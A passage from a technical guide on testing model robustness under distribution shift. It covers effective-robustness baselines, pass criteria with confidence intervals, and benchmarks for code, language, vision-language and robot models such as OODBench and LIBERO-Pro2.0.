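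The usual cause is a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow because the training cows stood in pastures. Relying on grass raises the model's ID score but makes it fail on cows at the beach. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular OOD datasets show OOD accuracy rising neatly with ID accuracy because they contain no shift that makes such shortcuts fail. On that view, a good fit is partly a sign that the test set lacks such shifts, which is a reason to test the road-sign classifier on photographs without the usual background, such as one of a motorway sign stored in a depot.

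### Comparing models with different training data

Effective robustness depends on the ID set, and models trained on different data have different ID sets. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using each dataset in turn as the ID set. Each time, the models trained on the other dataset looked more robust, although the models and their scores on the shifted set, ImageNet-V2, stayed the same.

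Suppose model A scores 80% on ImageNet and 50% on the web set, model B scores 50% and 80%, and both score 66.7% on the shifted data. If ImageNet is the only baseline, B looks more robust because it matches A on the shifted data despite a much lower baseline score. If the web set is the only baseline, A looks more robust for the same reason.

Shi and colleagues' solution is to use one ID set per training distribution and to fit a plane instead of a line:

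$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the accuracies on the two ID sets. If both weights are 0.5 and $b$ is 0, the plane predicts 66.7% for A and for B, and neither has any effective robustness. To fit the plane well, they also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets, which gave many combinations of $x$ and $y$.

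They did this for ImageNet against YFCC and for ImageNet against LAION, with about 100 models each time and four shifted sets (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet). The table gives average effective robustness in points:

| Models | ImageNet as the only ID set | Two ID sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on ImageNet, in the LAION comparison | −5.05 | −0.02 |

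The plane also predicts much better. For the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, $R^2$ rose from 0.216 to 0.982, and the typical prediction error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. Larger public CLIP models trained on LAION, which were not used in the fit, had an average effective robustness of 22.6 points with one ID set and 1.3 with two, but they still had an advantage of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-like models appear robust because of the choice of ID set. This is true of effective robustness, but CLIP models still score high on drawings, which is useful to a developer who needs to classify them. A web test set also contains some drawings, so controlling for accuracy on it removes part of these models' advantage on ImageNet-Sketch. The result fits Taori and colleagues' finding that broader training data was the only thing that helped on several shifts.

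The method requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which rules out most commercial models. Shi and colleagues also suggest not using the score when the quality of fit falls below a minimum. For models all trained on one dataset, they still recommend using the single ID set as well.

### Setting the pass criteria

The pass marks in the test plan should depend on how the system will be used. For road signs, a sensible starting point is the accuracy of the car's current classifier, or of people, on the same photographs. Effective robustness is useful for deciding which training method to develop further, but it is the wrong basis for a release decision, because a driver in snow needs the sign read correctly whether or not the model exceeds its predicted accuracy.

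A pass mark is clearest when the lower end of the interval has to be above it. With 250 labels and a pass mark of 85%, the classifier then needs about 225 right answers, or 90%. A classifier whose true accuracy is 85% would pass about 2% of the time, one at 90% about half the time, and one at 93% about 98% of the time. A team that expects 90% should therefore collect more labels or lower the mark before the test. Even if each of eight rows has a 98% chance of passing, the classifier will fail at least one of them about 15% of the time. The plan should say what happens after a failure, for example one repeat with 500 new labels, and rule out any further repeats.

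Ponnock's study of how image models learn from one another is a good example of disciplined scoring, though it is research and not a release test. He registered in advance the threshold below which he would treat a robustness gap as closed, made every training decision on ID validation data, and ran each trained model on the OOD sets exactly once. To compute the intervals, he randomly resampled the test images 10,000 times, using the same sample for every model each time so that the models were always compared on the same images. The gap fell below his threshold in two of three training runs, so a single run could have led him to either conclusion.

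For the road-sign classifier, part of the final report might look like this, with invented numbers and a separate line for each source of data:

| Test set | Right, of 250 | Accuracy (95% interval) | Gap from ID | Weakest sign type | Mark for the lower end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID photographs | 238 | 95.2% (91.8–97.5) | | Temporary, 27 of 30 | 90% | Pass |
| Programmed fog on the ID photographs | 222 | 88.8% (84.2–92.4) | 6.4 points | Speed limits, 46 of 60 | 80% | Pass |
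| Collected snow photographs | 205 | 82.0% (76.7–86.5) | 13.2 points | Temporary, 18 of 30 | 80% | Fail |
| Austria, summer, by day | 231 | 92.4% (88.4–95.4) | 2.8 points | Temporary, 25 of 30 | 85% | Pass |

The snow row fails even though its 82% accuracy is above the 80% threshold, because with only 250 labels the true accuracy could be below 80%. Temporary signs in snow are the obvious thing to examine next, but the developer needs more of them before drawing conclusions, because 18 correct out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 41% to 77%. Only the fog row is paired, and its net loss of 16 signs consists of 20 that the classifier stopped reading correctly and 4 that it started reading correctly.

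Below the table, the developer lists what a reader needs to check it: the source and date of each set, how many inputs the checkers discarded or left unclear, how many times anyone has run a model on each set, how many training runs the scores cover, and which conditions in the written description of use have no row. If the report includes effective robustness, it also gives the ID set, the baseline models and the $R^2$ of the fit.

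## Testing language, code, vision-language and robot models

Developers can test a chatbot, a coding model or a robot by following the same steps in the same order as for the road-sign classifier, but some steps are harder. Judging outputs is harder because a model that writes text or code can give many acceptable answers, rather than one label from a short list. It is also harder to alter a text input without changing the correct answer, because changing one word can turn a question into a different question, while adding fog to a photograph rarely changes its label. A general-purpose model may have trained on much of the public web, so there is no obvious in-distribution (ID) set to hold out.

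### Code models

Code models classify, write or repair programs. Their inputs shift when the code comes from a new programmer, a new project or a later period. To test for new projects, the developer holds out whole projects, because files from one project share names, helper functions and coding habits. Holding out all of an author's code tests for new programmers, and holding out code written after a cut-off date tests for later periods. People copy code between projects, so the developer also has to search for near-duplicates that appear on both sides of the split.

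For code models, the equivalent of adding artificial fog to an image is rewriting a program without changing its behaviour, such as by renaming a variable or turning a "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop. Ordinary text edits can break the program. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a synonym tool changes the variable name "count" to "amount", which the program never declares, so the program no longer compiles. The developer can run the original and the rewrite on the same tests to check that they behave alike. If the task is to repair a bug, the rewrite has to fail the same tests as the original.

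Rewriting a program can preserve its behaviour but produce code no programmer would write. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens and how much it matters. They applied 18 kinds of rewrite from earlier research to programs containing 225 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, and got 1,178 pairs of original and rewritten programs. (Elsewhere the paper gives 1,098 pairs and 220 bugs.) One of their examples renames the variable "val1" to "b5saeqw1".

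They first interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "natural" meant for a change to code. The interviews produced concrete criteria. Ten developers then judged the pairs and found 58.8% of the rewrites natural and 19.3% unnatural, leaving about 22% in neither group. Rewrites of whole statements did worst, with 62.4% judged unnatural.

Only 52.4% of the robustness failures came from natural rewrites, so leaving out the unnatural ones removes almost half of the failures. It also removes 41% of the tests, so if both percentages refer to the same pool of rewrites, the failure rate falls by only about a tenth. Le-Cong and colleagues also found that removing the unnatural rewrites changed how the repair tools compared with one another, which matters more to a developer choosing between tools.

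Natural rewrites alone changed the outcome for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs, depending on the tool. Overall, the tools produced fewer patches that passed the tests and fewer that were correct, though some rewrites led to a better patch than the original did.

Judging every pair by hand takes a lot of work, so Le-Cong and colleagues tried an automatic measure. A language model estimates how predictable each version of the code is, and the measure is the relative change in predictability from the original to the rewrite. Given one natural and one unnatural rewrite, this measure would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to replace the developers, but it could help decide which rewrites they review first.

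Models may also have memorised fixes from public bug collections. Defects4J, which grew from 357 bugs in 2014 to 835 in 2020, includes the corrected programs. A model that saw a fix in training may repair the original bug from memory but fail on a rewritten version because it no longer recognises it. The drop in performance would then reflect lost recall as well as poor robustness. Testing on bugs fixed after the model's training data were collected avoids most of this problem.

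### Language models

A language model continues or answers a piece of text, called a prompt. Users phrase the same request in different ways, make typing errors and write in dialect. The developer's instructions, which usually surround the user's text, also change between product versions.

Wording alone can change a model's score a lot. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that answer questions about pictures, then repeated the test with the same pictures and correct answers, adding one sentence to each question, "Let's break down the information step by step." On the ID pictures, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 78.1% and LLaVA-NeXT's from 84.8% to 65.0%. Gemini's rose from 91.1% to 94.4%, and Qwen2-VL's stayed at 90.7%.

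Part of that change may come from the scoring. Lin and colleagues found each answer by looking for "yes" or "no" in the model's text, and a long step-by-step answer can contain both words. A tester should read some of the answers to each wording before attributing the change to the model.

If the developer can choose the wording of the instructions, the test should vary it. Suppose five versions give accuracies of 88, 90, 91, 91 and 95%. The developer should report the average of 91% and the range of seven points. Reporting only the 95% would repeat the mistake of tuning on the test set.

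For paraphrases, the tester has to establish that the meaning is unchanged. A useful check is whether both versions have the same right answers. "Name a drug that lowers blood pressure" and "Name the drug that doctors prescribe most often for high blood pressure" look alike, but many right answers to the first are wrong for the second. One person can compare the two versions while another answers the paraphrase without seeing the original. If that answer doesn't match the reference answer, the tester should recheck the pair. A program can also flag any paraphrase that changes a number, unit, name or negation.

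Typing errors are the closest thing in text to programmed corruption, and testers can set their severity, for example as the share of words with an error. Real errors from users' messages are a better guide than random letter changes. A single wrong letter can reverse the meaning, as when "not" becomes "now", so these inputs need checking too.

Dialect is harder to imitate. A program that swaps a few words and endings may produce text that no speaker would write, as with "b5saeqw1". It is better to ask speakers to put each question in their own words and have other speakers of that dialect judge the meaning. In some dialects a double negative is still a negative, so an outsider may mark a correct paraphrase as wrong.

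Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. The tester needs to measure this variation before testing paraphrases. Suppose the result changes on 60 of 1,000 questions when each is asked twice in the same words, and on 90 when the second version is a paraphrase. Only the additional 30 or so changes are evidence of sensitivity to wording.

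A model can also pass a paraphrase test by ignoring the words. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test of robots that follow written instructions, includes reworded instructions with the same meaning. Rewording had little effect on most of the 17 robot models. π0.5 completed 93.3% of its attempts with either wording, and OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 94.6%. But when the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless text, they also saw high-scoring models make nearly the same movements. A paraphrase test therefore needs a second test that changes both the meaning of the instruction and the correct behaviour. A model that gives the same response in both tests has not shown that it understands the instruction.

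### Vision-language models and OODBench

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input, and the developer can alter either one. Finding out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures is harder. OODBench uses two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to pick pictures that are probably unfamiliar.

Lin and colleagues started from four image collections with human-labelled objects, two of everyday photographs and two of street scenes taken from cars. CLIP and BLIP-2 each scored how well an object's name matched the picture containing it. A model flagged the picture-object pair if the score was below 0.05 or if another name scored higher. Pairs that both models flagged went into a hard set, and pairs that only one flagged went into a simple set. The researchers then inspected a sample by hand. The rules tend to select objects that are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form.

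Each pair became two questions, whether the picture contains the object and whether it does not contain it, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The final benchmark has about 40,000 questions. The ID questions came from pairs that the selection had not flagged. All ten tested models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores are history:

| Model | ID pictures | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
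|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

Guessing scores 50%, so GPT-4o's lead over guessing shrank from 42 points to 15. Some of the drop comes from trouble with the negated question. Every object in the hard set appears in its picture, so the right answer to the plain question is always "yes". GPT-4o answered 71.0% of the plain questions correctly, and its overall accuracy of 65.1% implies about 59% on the negated ones. A developer who cares only whether the model sees the object should score the plain question separately and add questions about absent objects to catch a model that always says "yes".

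The drop in percentage points also depends on the task. GPT-4o scored 18 points lower on the hard set than on ID data when asked whether objects were present, 12 points lower when asked how many there were, and 6 points lower when asked which of two kinds was more numerous. Each time, it lost about a fifth to a quarter of its ID score, which was only 30.8% for the last question.

A serious objection to this way of choosing pictures is that the flagged and unflagged pairs come from the same four collections and are separated by two other models' scores. A set of snow scenes differs from its source in a condition that people can name and look for after release, whereas the hard set may differ mainly in being hard for models like CLIP, much as ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one classifier got wrong. Some of the tested models, such as LLaVA-NeXT, use CLIP to process their pictures. Removing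 the flagged pairs also leaves easier ID questions, so both choices widen the gap.

Lin and colleagues argue that OODBench's pictures differ from ordinary hard examples. They used a separate object detector to collect difficult examples from one of the photograph collections and tested nine models on them. Only 206 of the 5,079 pairs in OODBench's hard set for that collection, about 4%, were also among the detector's hard examples. The nine models lost between 6 and 33 points on the detector's examples and between 12 and 28 on OODBench's. The models that lost most on one set tended to lose least on the other.

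This shows that the two sets are different, but a detector and a caption-matching model can find different pictures hard. The result is equally consistent with pictures that are unfamiliar to most models and pictures that are hard for models like CLIP. Replacing one or both selectors with similar models changed the scores of the four rechecked models by at most 2.2 points. This suggests that the exact choice of selectors matters little, but all of them had learned to match pictures with text.

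The choice of two selectors has the same weakness, because it assumes that low accuracy means unfamiliar data. The tested models scored highest with one selector and lowest with two, and most of them recovered somewhat with three or four. Lin and colleagues took the lowest scores as a sign that two selectors came closest to the models' true OOD data.

As with errors from live use, the solution is to select pictures by a recorded property, such as the object's size or how much of it is hidden, and compare them with a random sample of all the pairs, including the difficult ones. OODBench is still useful for finding weaknesses, but its gap does not estimate how much worse a model will do in a new city or hospital.

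### When nobody can describe the training distribution

Even a published list of training data leaves room for argument about which examples are out of distribution for a model. Lin and colleagues surveyed 93 openly available vision-language models and kept the 50 with usable lists of training data that included COCO, one of the photograph collections the researchers used. They applied the OODBench rules to COCO's training pictures, then searched all the text that accompanied each picture in a model's training data for the name of the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, they could be confident that the text named the object in no more than 5% of the flagged pairs. With a limit of 2%, they could be confident for 27 models.

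So the models had rarely learned to connect those objects with those pictures, although the pictures were in the training data. Whether the pairs are OOD depends on whether the distribution covers pictures alone or pictures with their descriptions. The 50 models also include many sizes of the same few families, so they are far from 50 independent cases.

The training data of GPT-4o and Gemini are secret, so the researchers could only compare the size of their drops with those of open models. The drops were similar, but any difficult test set can cause a drop, so this is only weak evidence of what the models had seen. A chatbot may also train in several stages, first on web pages, then on written examples of good answers, and then on people's ratings, and each stage has its own distribution.

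In practice, developers replace the training distribution with a comparison set they can specify. The simplest consists of the unaltered version of each altered input, such as the original of a rewritten bug. This comparison works even if nobody knows how familiar the original was to the model. A second option is a labelled random sample of the requests the product now handles. For example, a company about to open its English-language chatbot to users in India could compare questions from Indian users with questions from its present users on the same topics. A third option, as with image classifiers, is a held-out part of any fine-tuning data. Any other comparison set is reported as a reference set.

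### Robot models

A robot policy is a model that repeatedly takes camera pictures, and often a written instruction, and returns the robot's next movements. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The tester has to score whole episodes because each movement changes what the robot sees next. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 97% of the time independently, the task succeeds only 74% of the time. A robot can also miss an object, try again and still finish.

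Comparing each movement with a recorded human demonstration would miss both effects, and the recorded movement may be wrong once the scene has changed. In one experiment, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* changed the scene during an episode and then replayed movements from an undisturbed run. Across five policies, the replay lowered success by 17 to 41 points compared with letting the policy continue.

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. LIBERO-Pro2.0 adds 42 kinds of change to 40 LIBERO tasks. Twenty-two of the changes are fixed before the episode begins, such as a moved target, a shifted camera or a constant delay in the controls. The other 20 happen while the robot acts, for example when an obstacle appears or a carried object turns up back on the table. People reviewed each of the 1,648 valid pairs of task and change six times, watching more than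 82 hours of video to check that each task was still possible.

The researchers reserved eight tasks for testing and ran 17 policies on them. An episode counted as a success only if the policy completed the original task within the time limit. Averaged over all policies, success fell by about 32 points under fixed changes and 26.5 points under changes during the episode. Five of the policies scored as follows:

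| Policy | Original tasks | Fixed changes | Changes while acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

FastWAM outperformed π0.5 on the original tasks but did worse than it under both kinds of change. The averages also hide near-total failures. Under one fixed change to the timing of the controls, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in 5% of episodes or fewer, while LingBot-VA succeeded in 86.7%. Tests on still images have no equivalent of this change.

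A change that is present from the start tests whether the policy can handle an unfamiliar scene, while a change during the episode tests whether it detects the change and adapts. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the container or surface where it had to put the object started in a new position, but in 29.2% when that target moved after the robot had picked up the object. The order was reversed for the camera, with 6.3% success under a fixed offset and 60.8% when the camera moved during the episode. The two camera tests also differ in duration, since the fixed offset lasts the whole episode and the movement can be brief. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of timing should keep the size and final state of the change the same.

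Robot models' recovery from faults varies just as much. When a fault held the gripper open on its first attempt to grasp, OpenVLA-OFT still finished 93.3% of its episodes and π0.5 finished 87.6%. When the test put a carried object back down elsewhere within reach, OpenVLA-OFT finished 18.3% and π0.5 finished 65.3%.

Combining changes gave the most dramatic result, but probably also the least reliable one. Five policies each succeeded at least 69.6% of the time when an object had to fit a tighter opening and at least 86.7% of the time when the object's colour changed, but only 9.2% to 12.9% of the time with both changes. The researchers conclude that robustness to single changes does not reliably carry over to combinations. However, since five quite different policies all succeeded about one time in eight, the result may also mean that only one of the test's eight tasks was still feasible.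 The 1,648 reviewed cases contain one change each, so testers who combine changes should review those cases too.

Using only eight tasks also limits precision. Most scores are consistent with 30 episodes for each task, or 240 for each change. If the correlation between episodes of the same task is 0.3, the formula for repeated copies of one photograph makes the 240 episodes equivalent to about 25 independent ones. At 60% success, the margin of error for tasks of this kind in general would then be about 19 points. Some policies' earlier training may also have included the eight tasks, and the test runs entirely in simulation and never varies an object's weight or friction.

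A success rate doesn't show how the robot behaved on the way. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, tested five camera-based navigation models on two real robots in five places, and also recorded collisions, distance travelled and distance left to the goal. In a straight corridor under four metres long, the models GNM and ViNT succeeded in all three trials and stopped an average of 0.33 and 0.40 metres from the goal. On a 19-metre route through a snowy car park, the same robot ended 1.12 metres from the goal with GNM and 9.96 metres with ViNT.

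The second route was longer as well as snowier, so snow alone may not explain the difference. The robot used on both routes had no built-in collision avoidance, whereas the other robot's controller prevented collisions. Guerrier and colleagues ended each trial at the first collision, so an early collision also shortened the distance travelled. Testers should therefore report the number of collisions alongside the distances and state which safety systems were running.
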